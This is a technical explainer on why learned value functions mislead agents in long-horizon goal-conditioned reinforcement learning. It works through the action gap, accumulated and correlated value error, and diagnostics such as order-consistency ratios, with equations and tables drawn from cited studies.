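*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) proposes an explanation for why agents often act almost optimally while their value estimates are still far from correct. The explanation is based on the action gap, the difference in true value between the best action at a state and the next best.

Suppose a state has two actions and each estimated value is off by at most $E$. If the gap between the actions' true values exceeds $2E$, the errors cannot reverse the order of the estimates, so the agent picks the better action. If the gap is smaller than $2E$, the agent may pick the worse action, but it then loses less than $2E$ in value. The expected loss per decision is therefore at most $2E$ times the share of decisions made at states with a gap below $2E$. Where small gaps are rare, both factors shrink as the estimates improve. If that share is at most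 proportional to $(2E)^\zeta$, the bound on the policy's loss is proportional to $E^{1+\zeta}$, whereas Singh and Yee's bound is proportional to $E$.

Farahmand ran value iteration on a chain of 500 states with partly random moves and $\gamma = 0.95$. Over $k$ rounds, the value error shrank like $0.95^k$, and the policy's loss shrank roughly like $0.95^{1.85k}$. At those rates, 50 rounds would cut the error to 8% of its starting size and the loss to 0.9%.

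A long corridor with heavy discounting is a bad case for this argument, because small gaps are common there.

### One wrong step in the corridor

Put the agent $T$ steps from the goal. A step towards the goal leaves $T-1$ steps, and a step away leaves $T+1$. With a reward of $-1$ per step, the difference in value between the two positions is

$$V^*_{T-1} - V^*_{T+1} = \frac{\gamma^{T-1} - \gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} = \gamma^{T-1}(1+\gamma).$$

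A wrong step lengthens the trip by two steps, one to go the wrong way and one to come back. The agent pays for them at the end, because it now arrives two steps later, and discounting has shrunk those two penalties to $\gamma^{T-1}$ and $\gamma^T$. (The gap between the two actions' $Q$ values has one more factor of $\gamma$, which makes almost no difference.)

| Steps to the goal | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.995$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
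|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.81 | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.013 | 0.00009 |

At $\gamma = 0.999$, every position in the corridor has a gap of at least 0.74, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.37 for value errors. At $\gamma = 0.99$, almost half of the positions have a gap below 0.01. At this discount, the two neighbours of the start have values of about $-100$ that differ by less than one part in a million. Near 100, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000076 apart, so the difference between the two values is about 11 times that spacing.

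Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version. A state that is $\Delta$ steps closer to the goal than another, which is itself $d$ steps away, has a value higher by

$$\gamma^{d-\Delta}\,\frac{1-\gamma^\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Setting $d = T+1$ and $\Delta = 2$ gives the corridor's gap. The first factor depends on how far away the goal is, and the second on how far apart the two states are. Comparing states 25 steps apart at the far end of the corridor raises the difference to about 9 at $\gamma = 0.999$, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is still only 0.001.

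One wrong step costs little only if the agent corrects it. Suppose that the agent steps left at the start, steps right from the position behind it, and repeats this forever. It then pays the gap of 0.74 at every second step, and the discounted sum of those payments is

$$\frac{\gamma^{1000}(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{\gamma^{1000}}{1-\gamma} \approx 368,$$

which is exactly the loss of an agent that never reaches the goal. A learned value function is fixed once training ends, so an agent that acts greedily on it makes the same mistake each time it returns to the same position.

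The small gap also weakens policy extraction, even if every value is exact. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, advantage-weighted regression gives a recorded step to the right from the start about nine times the weight of a step to the left. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the ratio is 1.0003, so the method is nearly the same as behaviour cloning.

A distant goal gives a weak signal because values shrink with distance, while the learner's errors do not shrink in proportion. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, points out that a factor common to all actions does not by itself weaken the preference between them. With a reward of 1 on arrival and $\gamma = 0.99$, the two neighbours of a start state 1,000 steps from the goal have values around 0.00004, yet one is 2% higher than the other, as it would be at any distance. If errors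 shrank in proportion to the values, a learner would rank the neighbours as well from 1,000 steps away as from 10. But ordinary squared-error training penalizes an error of 0.01 equally whether the true value is 0.9 or 0.00004.

### Recorded actions and distant goals

Imitation has a similar weakness that does not involve value estimates. Hindsight relabelling pairs each recorded action with a later state as its goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, prove that, for data from a policy without memory, the information that the later state carries about the action never increases with the number of steps between them. This information falls whenever paths that began with different actions merge. For example, an agent may make a mistake, correct it and end up where a better agent would have been. Similarly, a robot can put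 three objects in place in up to six orders, all with the same result.

The corridor shows how fast the signal weakens. If the recorded agent moved at random and is $x$ positions to the right $k$ steps later, then a share $(1+x/k)/2$ of its steps went right, which is also the probability that its first step did. A random walk typically covers a distance of about $\sqrt{k}$. At that distance, the first step moves towards the relabelled goal 66% of the time when the goal is 10 steps later, and 52% of the time when it is 1,000 steps later.

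Zhou and colleagues combine the two effects in one bound on how much a value-weighted imitation policy can differ from one that ignores the goal. One term contains the spread of the values across recorded actions, relative to how strongly the method weights them. The other is the information the goal gives about the action. Both terms shrink as the goal gets farther away, so the policy approaches whatever the recorded agent usually did in that state.

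### How noise produces wrong actions

Real value estimates contain errors as well. Park and colleagues, in *HIQL*, calculated how often such errors reverse the choice in the corridor. They set $\gamma = 1$, so the optimal value is minus the distance and the action gap is 2 everywhere. They then assume that every learned value has a random error proportional to its distance from the goal:

$$\hat V(s,g) = V^*(s,g)\,(1+\sigma z_{s,g}),$$

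where $z_{s,g}$ follows a standard normal distribution, independently for every pair of state and goal. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the error has a spread of 2 for a position 100 steps away and 20 for one 1,000 steps away.

They consider a flat policy, which picks actions for the final goal directly. From $T$ steps away, it compares the learned values of the positions ahead and behind:

$$\hat V_{\text{ahead}} = -(T-1)(1+\sigma z_1), \qquad \hat V_{\text{behind}} = -(T+1)(1+\sigma z_2).$$

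Subtracting gives

$$\hat V_{\text{ahead}} - \hat V_{\text{behind}} = 2 - \sigma(T-1)z_1 + \sigma(T+1)z_2.$$

The 2 is the signal. The other two terms are independent normal errors, so their variances add:

$$\sigma^2\left[(T-1)^2 + (T+1)^2\right] = 2\sigma^2(T^2+1).$$

The agent goes the wrong way when the combined error falls below $-2$. Writing $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and dividing the signal by the spread, the probability of a wrong action is

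$$\Phi\left(-\frac{2}{\sigma\sqrt{2(T^2+1)}}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right).$$

The fraction is the value signal-to-noise ratio, the true difference between the candidate next states divided by the spread of the error in that difference. With $\sigma = 0.02$, it falls from 7 at 10 steps to 0.71 at 100 steps and 0.07 at 1,000 steps. The probability of a wrong action rises from practically zero to 24% and then 47%, close to a coin flip. (Park and colleagues apply the same formula twice to bound the error of a policy that first picks a nearby subgoal.)

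The formula predicts that the values point the wrong way at about 395 of the 1,000 positions. An agent acting greedily on these fixed values would get stuck at the first such position, stepping back and forth between two positions. A policy that picks actions at random, with a slight preference for the better one, would eventually reach the goal.

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) restates the formula with independent normal noise and bases its comparison of planning methods on it.

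### What HIQL measured in Procgen Maze

In 2023, Park and colleagues also measured value noise in Procgen Maze, a maze game that the agent sees as images. They trained on recordings of an optimal player in 500 or 1,000 mazes and tested on those mazes and on new ones. The spread of the learned values generally grew with the true distance to the goal.

They then counted how often each learned policy chose the correct action. In new mazes, the flat policy trained with IQL was right 60.3% of the time over all goals, but only 47.5% of the time, with an uncertainty of 8.6 points, for goals at least 50 steps away. The policy that first picked a subgoal was right 59.9% of the time for those distant goals. Even in the training mazes, the flat policy was right only 49.3% of the time for distant goals. A maze can offer more than two moves, so an accuracy of 47.5% does not imply random choice.

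These results support the assumption that value noise grows with distance and show that flat policies do worse when the goal is far away. They do not test whether the noise is independent between neighbouring states, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be in continuous environments, especially when a smooth network represents the values.

### Errors that neighbouring states share

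Independence matters a great deal, because one-step TD learning builds the value of each position from the value of the next one. Take the error recursion for the corridor, with $\epsilon$ for the error that each update adds. Two steps of it connect the error behind the agent to the error ahead:

$$e_{\text{behind}} = \epsilon_{\text{behind}} + \gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{here}} + \gamma^2 e_{\text{ahead}}.$$

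The error in the comparison is therefore

$$e_{\text{ahead}} - e_{\text{behind}} = (1-\gamma^2)\,e_{\text{ahead}} - \epsilon_{\text{behind}} - \gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{here}}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.999$ the factor $1-\gamma^2$ is 0.002, so an accumulated error of 100 at the position ahead changes the comparison by only 0.2. Almost all of the error accumulated between the goal and the agent cancels, but the errors from the last two updates remain. If the updates add independent errors, the accumulated errors at the positions ahead and behind have a correlation of about 0.998 at the start of the corridor.

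Park and colleagues' formula is easy to redo with correlated noise. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference becomes

$$\sigma^2\left[(T-1)^2 + (T+1)^2 - 2\rho(T^2-1)\right] = 2\sigma^2\left[(1-\rho)T^2 + 1 + \rho\right],$$

and the probability of a wrong action is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{(1-\rho)T^2+1+\rho}}\right).$$

For large $T$, a noise correlation of $\rho$ is like multiplying the distance to the goal by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.99, a goal 1,000 steps away is as hard as one 100 steps away with independent noise. The table again uses $\sigma = 0.02$.

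| Correlation between neighbours' errors | Wrong action, 100 steps away | Wrong action, 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 41% |
| 0.99 | about 0 | 24% |
| 0.998 | about 0 | 5.7% |
| 0.999 | about 0 | 1.3% |

Each value error is the same size in every row. An agent with a value error of 20 at the start can choose correctly almost always or choose almost at random. Its choices depend on the error in value differences, and the absolute error is a poor guide to that. *RewardFlow* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, makes the same observation about rewards computed as the difference between two states' potentials. The error in such a reward depends on the difference between the two potentials' errors.

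Zhang's analysis compares two behaviours that receive the same rewards until step $T$ and differ only in their chance of reaching the goal at that step. Their values at step $t$ differ by at most $\gamma^{T-t}$, which is 0.37 when $T$ is 1,000 steps after $t$ and $\gamma = 0.999$. Zhang then assumes that value errors are random, following a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale $b$, and shows that the difference exceeds the error with probability at most $2\gamma^{T-t}/(eb)$. In the same example with $b = 2$, this bound is 13.5%. But the bound uses the error in a single estimate, which includes any error the two behaviours share. Shared error cancels when the behaviours are compared, so the bound can make the signal look weaker than it is.

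Discounting is different, because it shrinks the signal itself and no cancellation restores it. Suppose that each update adds an independent error with a spread of 0.63. Without discounting, the accumulated error 1,000 steps from the goal then has a spread of 20, as in Park and colleagues' model. The error in the difference between neighbours has a spread of about 0.89 at every distance. Dividing the true gap by 0.89 gives the following probabilities of a wrong action:

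| Steps to the goal | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 21% | 50% |

In this model, distance affects the choice only with discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the choice at the start is no better than chance, even though the accumulated error there is much smaller than at $\gamma = 1$. Raising the discount factor strengthens the signal, but with a real network it can also increase the errors.

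### When the errors do not cancel

Errors in neighbouring values cancel only if the values come from the same chain of updates, and at a fork they may not. Suppose that one route to the goal takes 1,000 steps and the other 1,010, with no discounting and the same update errors as before. Each route has its own chain, so the errors in the two values are independent, each with a spread of 20. The error in their difference has a spread of about 28, while the true difference is 10, so the agent takes the longer route 36% of the time. This adds only ten steps, but a bias on one route can add more. If every update on a 1,100-step route is 0.1 too high, the route looks 990 steps long and the agent prefers it to the 1,000-step route. The agent still reaches the goal in both cases, as long as both routes exist.

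Offline data can create separate chains even along a single corridor. Neighbouring positions may appear in different recorded trajectories, with different detours and numbers of samples, so the errors in their values may differ.

The danger is greater if one of the routes does not exist, as with the corridor's unrecorded jump. The maximum then picks an overestimate that affects one option rather than all of them. Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) found a version of this in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* when they converted learned values into distances and searched for the shortest path between recorded states. Some distances across gaps in the environment were far too short, and a search that minimized the raw estimates chose these "wormholes", so the path was often impossible to follow.

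They also checked whether the learned distances were consistent, since going directly from one state to another should never take longer than going through a third. Among groups of three states with small learned distances between them, the average violation was 0.002 to 3.1 steps, depending on the learning method. Among all groups of three, it was 575 to 588 steps. The learned values were therefore nearly consistent over short distances but badly inconsistent over long ones. The check does not directly compare two neighbouring states with the same distant goal, so it cannot show how much of the error cancels in a choice between actions.

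Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, examined HIQL's learned values along near-optimal trajectories of 250 to 2,000 steps in four long-horizon tasks. The values should rise all the way to the goal, a property they call order consistency. The learned values closely matched the optimal ones near the goal, but beyond a certain distance they rose and fell irregularly, and a later state often had a lower value than an earlier one. The compared states were 25 steps apart for the ant and 100 for the humanoid, so the true differences were much larger than those between single actions. Shared errors evidently do not cancel well enough in these tasks to keep the values in order, even along one good route.

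Dutenhefner and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. They calculated the rank correlation between the learned difference in value and the true progress towards the goal, using the pairs of states that a subgoal-picking policy trains on. In the point maze, with values from one-step updates, the correlation was high for nearby goals but fell to about zero by half the farthest distance they tested. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *Goal-Reaching Policy Learning from Non-Expert Observations via Effective Subgoal Guidance* that their learned values become unreliable as distance increases.

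The network is a likely source of irregular errors. It fits all states and goals with one set of parameters, so its values can miss their targets by different amounts at neighboring positions. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the network's structure while keeping the action-free variant of IQL as the learning method. As the discount factor rose, plain networks quickly lost order consistency, in some cases until the ordering was random. Quasimetric networks, which are built so that their outputs behave like distances, lost less of it, although they still degraded clearly in a giant ant maze. Because the network's structure affects the result this much, accumulation of error along the chain cannot be the only cause.

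A network can also fail by being too smooth. If it barely distinguishes two neighbouring positions, their errors cancel, but the true difference between their values disappears too. In the ant maze, only two of the 29 numbers that describe the agent's state give its position. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) added 256 fixed wave-like functions of those two numbers to the state, which makes nearby positions easier to tell apart. Success in the large ant maze rose from 32% to 84%.

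Better information about the goal had little effect by comparison. Giving the agent exact distances to the goal from a set of landmarks left success at 30%, and replacing those distances with random numbers that only identified the goal's location gave 32%. When Sakib and colleagues corrupted the distances so much that distant goals ranked in reverse order, success fell by only 6.4 points. Random numbers that identified the agent's own location more than doubled success. Exact distances to the agent's own location helped less than random numbers did, which Sakib and colleagues attribute to how smoothly distances change from one maze cell to the next.

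These results fit the idea that the network blurs neighbouring positions, but the improvement could come from the policy network as much as from the value network. The method did not produce the same gains in the point maze or on manipulation tasks. Sakib and colleagues ruled out network size and input scale as explanations but did not identify the mechanism.

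## Measuring whether a value function has accumulated error

An agent can miss a distant goal because its values are wrong, because its policy makes poor use of good values, or because the dataset never covers the way there. Five checks test the first possibility. A practitioner would usually run them in this order:

| Check | What it needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compare TD error with value error | True values for some states | Small TD error, large value error |
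| Plot value error against distance | True values at many distances | Error that grows with distance from the goal |
| Convert values to distances | Good trajectories | Distances that flatten out or reverse |
| Compute the order-consistency ratio | Good trajectories | A ratio well below 1 |
| Compare values with observed returns | The dataset | Values below returns that the data achieved |

### TD error and value error

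Training code usually logs the TD error, so it is the first number to look at. It is a poor guide to value error, and rearranging the error recursion gives the reason:

$$\epsilon_t = e_t - \gamma\, e_{t+1}.$$

The TD error at a state is the value error there minus the discounted value error at the next state, so error shared by the two states mostly cancels. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a value error of 100 at every state produces a TD error of only 0.1. Value errors of size 1 with random signs produce TD errors with an average magnitude of about 1, which is ten times as large even though the value errors are 100 times smaller.

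*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) turns this into bounds for the value of a fixed policy. The bounds use the Bellman error, which is the TD error averaged over random outcomes, so the two are equal if the environment and the policy are deterministic. If the absolute Bellman error, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits, is 1, the average value error can be anything from about 0.5 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

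Even the upper bound fails if the dataset lacks a transition that the policy would use. Suppose that the corridor data contain every step from the start to the midpoint and nothing after that. The true value of the midpoint is $-394$ at $\gamma = 0.999$, but no recorded step constrains it, and the network might output $-100$. The TD error can then be zero throughout the dataset while the start has a value of $-454$ instead of $-632$. Values can also fit their targets before training has finished. In the earlier example with a lagging target network, every value fits its target after 100,000 updates, but the start's value is still about $-394$.

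Fujimoto and colleagues tested how often this matters in practice, using five simulated robots and an expert policy whose true value they could measure by running it. They compared two ways of training on one-step targets. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the prediction and the target together to make the TD error small. Fitted Q-evaluation, like most current methods, adjusts only the prediction and takes the target from a separate, fixed copy. On data from a noisy version of the expert, Bellman residual minimization had far smaller TD errors but larger value errors on all five robots. For the humanoid at the highest noise level, its mean squared TD error was 0.07 and its value error was 63% of the average true value, compared with 484 and 10% for fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation's own training loss, measured against the fixed copy, was no better as a guide to value error.

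Fujimoto and colleagues found that TD error and value error were strongly correlated when they looked at one algorithm at a time, with data from the policy they were evaluating. A rising TD error can therefore still be a sign that a run is getting worse, but a lower TD error is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. The sign is less reliable in offline training, because the dataset rarely comes from the policy of interest.

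TD error can be defined as the difference between successive predictions or as the difference between a bootstrapped target and a prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) finds that the two give increasingly different values as networks become more nonlinear, so the TD errors computed by two codebases may not be the same quantity.

Another simple check is whether the estimates fall within the possible range. With a reward of $-1$ per step and 0 at the goal, no true value can be above 0 or below $-1/(1-\gamma)$. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) plots the average Q-value during training on the giant humanoid maze. In 14 of 15 runs with one-step TD, the average rose above zero and reached magnitudes above 900. A value function can pass this check and still have large errors, because at $\gamma = 0.999$ the permitted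 range is 1,000 wide. For example, Thrun and Schwartz's formula predicts an overestimate of 421 at the start of a 1,000-step chain, which the check would miss.

### The combination lock

To compare TD error with value error, a researcher needs an environment with known true values. Park and colleagues used one called combination-lock in *Horizon Reduction*. It has $H$ states in a line and two actions. At each state, the correct action moves the agent one step forward, and the other sends it back to the first state. The agent receives a reward of $-1$ per step until it reaches the last state, and rewards are not discounted, so the true value of a correct action is minus the number of steps remaining.

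The order of the states and the correct actions are random but fixed. The network receives each state as a binary code, 8 digits long for 256 states and 12 for 4,096. Because the order is random, the code doesn't indicate how far along the line a state is, and the network has to memorize every correct action.

Park and colleagues trained two versions of DQN (deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network) on this task, one with one-step targets and the other with 64-step targets, with $H$ ranging from 256 to 4,096. Both versions used the same three-layer network, 5 million training steps, and double Q-learning to limit overestimation. At $H = 4{,}096$, the value of the first state depends on a chain of about 4,095 updates with one-step targets and about 64 with 64-step targets.

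Each version trained on its own dataset. The one-step dataset consisted of state-action pairs, with all $2H$ pairs sampled equally often. Each sequence in the 64-step dataset started from a random state and contained either 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones, with equal probability. One-step DQN did worse on the 64-step data, and 64-step DQN cannot train on isolated steps, so using separate datasets compared each method at its best.

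Park and colleagues found that the success rate of one-step DQN fell faster than that of 64-step DQN as the horizon grew. The two had similar TD errors, measured as the training loss over the last million steps, but one-step DQN had much larger value errors at the end of training. Within an episode, value error grew with distance from the end. They also varied the network size, the learning rate and the target network's update rate, and none of these closed the gap to 64-step DQN.

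This is good evidence that bootstrapping through many links can accumulate error by itself, because the data cover every action, there is no separate policy network, and discounting plays no part. The difference in success rates is harder to interpret, for two reasons.

First, Park and colleagues averaged success over all evaluations, including early ones. If the network did not generalize between states, the target network's lag of about 200 updates per link would total about 819,000 updates over a chain of 4,095 links, or 16% of the training run. One-step DQN could fail throughout that period without any accumulated error. They measured the final value error after 5 million steps, so it does not have this problem.

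Second, the 64-step data make wrong actions look worse than they are. A wrong action at the first state adds only one step, but its 64-step target includes the penalties for 64 wrong moves in a row, which widens the gap between the two actions from 1 to 64. The wider gap makes the correct action easier to identify, but it cannot explain why 64-step DQN estimates the remaining steps more accurately.

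Longer targets reduce the error but don't remove it. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) adapted the task to many goals to compare other learning methods. With 2,048 states, they measured a mean error of 9.10 steps for 64-step TD on goals at least 1,024 steps away.

### The shape of the error curve

A plot of value error against distance from the goal is more informative than an average because its shape hints at the cause. Without discounting, a constant bias in each update makes the error grow in proportion to distance, while independent noise makes it grow with the square root of distance. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps from the goal therefore multiplies the error by 10 under constant bias and by about 3.2 under independent noise. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the factors are 6.6 and 2.2. A large error close to the goal suggests a different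 problem, such as a bug in the reward or too little data in that region.

Plotting the average signed error and its spread separately helps distinguish bias from noise. A third curve, showing the error in the difference in value between neighbouring states, is closer to what the policy uses. Without it, the error can look more harmful than it is, because errors that neighbouring states share do not change the agent's choices.

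Discounting can make the plot misleading in the other direction. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a network that outputs $-100$ for every state more than 500 steps from the goal has a value error below 0.7 at all of them. The plot shows little error, but because the values are identical, they can't be used to tell which of those states is closer to the goal.

### Substitutes for the true value

Realistic benchmarks do not provide true values. Jeon and Lee point out that OGBench has no formula for the optimal distance, and that any substitute adds a discretization error that grows with the horizon. Computing the exact distance for the ant would require finding the shortest sequence of motor commands between two complete states of its body, including joint angles and velocities.

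One substitute is to divide the maze into cells, find the shortest path through them and multiply the number of cells on that path by a typical crossing time. If an optimal ant needs 18 steps per cell and the estimate is 20, the substitute is off by 2 steps after one cell and by 100 after 50. Plotted against distance, this error looks the same as a constant bias per cell in the value function.

Ahn and colleagues ran the expert policies that had generated the OGBench data, recorded near-optimal trajectories to specified goals, and used the number of remaining steps as the true distance, so they did not need the map. If the expert takes 10% more steps than necessary, a perfect value function will appear to underestimate every distance by 9%. The method also supplies true values only for states on the recorded routes, so it cannot detect states off those routes whose values are too high.

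Other approaches lack either realism or ground truth. The combination lock has exact values but doesn't involve the difficulty of controlling a body. Opryshko and colleagues tested whether a direct route is ever longer than a detour, according to the learned distances. This test works on any learned distances and needs no true values, but distances can pass it and still be wrong, because doubling all of them doesn't change the result.

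### Converting values to distances

Discounted values are hard to read, since a difference of 1 can stand for one step near the goal and for hundreds far away. With a reward of $-1$ per step, Ahn and colleagues convert a learned value $V$ into an estimated number of steps by inverting the formula for the optimal value:

$$\hat d(s,g) = \frac{\log\big(1 + (1-\gamma)V(s,g)\big)}{\log\gamma}.$$

The value at the start of the corridor should convert to 1,000 steps. With a bias of 0.1 per update and $\gamma = 0.999$, the value is $-569$, which converts to 841 steps.

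Along a good trajectory, the estimated distance to the goal should fall by one with every step. Two kinds of error matter most. In a flat stretch, the estimate stays the same as the agent gets closer, so the values give no direction. In a reversal, the estimate rises as the agent gets closer, so the values favour going back. Ahn and colleagues found reversals in HIQL's values beyond a certain distance from the goal.

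A flat stretch can also mean that training has not finished. In the example with the lagging target network, every position more than 500 steps from the goal has a value that implies it is about 500 steps away. Plots from several checkpoints can separate the two explanations. If the flat region starts farther from the goal at each later checkpoint, information is still spreading and longer training should help. If the edge stays in place, something else is causing it.

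The conversion to steps magnifies small errors where discounting has flattened the values. At the start of the corridor, a value error of 1 changes the estimate by about 2.7 steps at $\gamma = 0.999$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a value only 0.01 too high converts to 881 steps instead of 1,000, and a value 0.01 too low falls below the limit of $-100$, where the logarithm does not exist. Code that clips such values will draw a flat line caused by the clipping. A ragged curve at a low discount factor therefore may not indicate much accumulated error, although it does mean the values are useless for choosing between distant states.

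### The order-consistency ratio

The ratio reduces such a plot to one number. Take an optimal trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ that ends at the goal $g$. A value function is order consistent for two of its states if the later one has the higher value. Ahn and colleagues compare states $k$ steps apart and count how often this holds:

$$r^c(V) = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T-k} \mathbb{1}\big[V(s_{t+k},g) > V(s_t,g)\big].$$

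Here is a six-step trajectory with invented values and no discounting:

| Steps to the goal | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | -6 | -5 | -4 | -3 | -2 | -1 | 0 |
| Learned value | -5.0 | -4.2 | -4.4 | -4.5 | -2.1 | -1.0 | 0 |

With $k = 2$ there are five comparisons, and one fails because the value falls from $-4.2$ to $-4.5$ between five and three steps from the goal. The ratio is $4/5 = 0.8$. With $k = 1$, two of six comparisons fail and the ratio is 0.67.

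*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses a variant that compares every pair of states on the trajectory. In the example, 18 of 21 pairs are in order, which gives 0.86. The same values can therefore score 0.67, 0.8 or 0.86, so a ratio means little without the spacing. The spacing should match the decision the values are used for. A flat policy chooses between neighbouring states, while HIQL's upper policy chooses subgoals 25 or 100 steps ahead. Ahn and colleagues used these two spacings for the ant and the humanoid.

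They measured HIQL's ratio on four tasks, averaging over five trajectories per environment and eight training runs:

| Task | Order-consistency ratio | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, noisy exploratory data | 0.75 | 4% |
| Ant, giant maze, short recorded trips | 0.91 | 2% |
| Humanoid, large maze, short recorded trips | 0.76 | 28% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short recorded trips | 0.71 | 3% |

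(The success rates come from their full results. Their summary table lists 12% and 28% for the two humanoid tasks, which look like entries from neighbouring rows.)

On the giant humanoid maze, 29% of the comparisons were in the wrong order, although the states were 100 steps apart and the routes were near-optimal. This is strong evidence that the values are wrong at long range. But the proportion of comparisons in the correct order does not predict success. The ant in the giant maze had the highest proportion and the lowest success rate.

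*Latent Representation Alignment* calls a high order consistency ratio necessary but not sufficient for good performance. One reason is that the ratio covers only states on good routes, and an agent that makes one bad choice ends up elsewhere, where the values may be much worse. In the paper's maps of learned values in the large ant maze, a plain network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the far side of a wall, an error that no single route would reveal. Where the state space allows it, mapping the values over all positions is a useful addition to the ratio.

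An average over the whole route also doesn't show where the values are out of order. A ratio of 0.71 could mean that 29% of comparisons fail at every distance, or that the values are in perfect order near the goal and in random order over the farthest 58% of the route. Accumulated error would tend to produce the second pattern, so the ratio is more informative when computed separately for near and far states.

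Flat regions also make the ratio harder to interpret, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. A constant value function scores 0 and a random one about 0.5. The unfinished corridor run, whose values are perfect within 500 steps and flat beyond that, would score about 0.51 with $k = 25$. From the ratio alone, its values would look random, but the distance plot would show that they are fine in half of the corridor.

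Disorder in a value function also does not prove that bootstrapping caused it. *Latent Representation Alignment* found irregular ripples throughout the maze when it mapped the output of contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to recognize states that come later in the same trajectory and uses no bootstrapped targets. Before attributing a low ratio to accumulated error, a practitioner should therefore shorten the chain of updates, for example with 64-step targets, and see whether the ratio improves.

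### Comparing values with observed returns

The last check needs no expert or simulator. It compares the value function with the discounted sum of rewards from each state onward in recorded trajectories that reached a goal. Like the Monte Carlo estimates that Park and colleagues describe in *Transitive RL*, this sum measures what the recorded agent achieved, which isn't necessarily the true value. A value function that stitches trajectories together should often disagree with it.

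The returns give a lower bound on the optimal value because, as Abraham and colleagues note, no recorded sequence of actions can do better on average than acting optimally. The trajectory that took 1,400 steps to cover the corridor had a return of $-754$ at $\gamma = 0.999$, so a learned value of $-800$ for the start is certainly too low. The correct value, $-632$, is above the bound, but so is $-500$, which is far too high. The check can therefore catch underestimates but not the overestimates that the maximum in Q-learning tends to produce. In an environment with random outcomes, a single lucky return can exceed the optimal average, so the bound applies to averages over many trajectories.

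The agent's top speed sets an upper bound on the true value. If the agent can move at most one unit per step, a goal 1,000 units away takes at least 1,000 steps, so with a reward of $-1$ per step and a discount factor of 0.999, any value above $-632$ is an overestimate. In a maze, the straight-line distance divided by the robot's top speed gives a minimum travel time, and so a looser bound. If the value function wrongly spreads high values through a thick wall, this bound reveals the error only when the estimate implies a path shorter than the straight line through the wall.

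With $\kappa = 0.5$, IQL learns the value of the policy that collected the data, so the observed returns are a fair reference for it. A practitioner can train a second value function this way, with the same network and one-step targets, and compare it with those returns. A gap that widens with distance then points to error in the learning.

Hindsight relabelling biases this comparison. Only trajectories that reached a goal supply a return for it, whereas the learned value also accounts for those that did not, so the returns are higher than the policy's average. Using trajectories from an agent that was actually heading for the goal largely avoids this problem. A good match at $\kappa = 0.5$ also does not show that the original value function is free of error, because the loss at $\kappa = 0.9$ favours high estimates and so adds an upward bias that is absent from the test run.

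## How a flawed value function misleads the policy, and how to find which part has failed

These checks can show that a value function is wrong, but not that its errors cause the agent to fail. Whether they do depends partly on how the policy uses the values. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses the sign and size of value differences, DDPG+BC uses the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, and rejection sampling uses only the ranking of a few sampled actions. An error that makes one method fail may therefore not affect another, and some policies fail even with correct values.

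### AWR and the sign of the advantage

At the start of the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.999$, a step to the right raises the value by 0.368 and a step to the left lowers it by the same amount. Using these differences as advantages, AWR with $\alpha = 3$ gives a recorded step to the right a weight of $e^{1.10} = 3.02$ and a step to the left a weight of 0.33. If the dataset contains both steps equally often, the trained policy goes right 90% of the time.

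Now suppose that the learned value is 0.5 too low for the position ahead and 0.5 too high for the position behind. Both errors are less than 0.1% of the values themselves, which are near $-632$. But the advantages become $-0.132$ for the step to the right and $+0.132$ for the step to the left, and the weights reverse:

| Error ahead | Error behind | Weight of right | Weight of left | Policy goes right |
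|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.02 | 0.33 | 90% |
| -0.5 | +0.5 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 31% |
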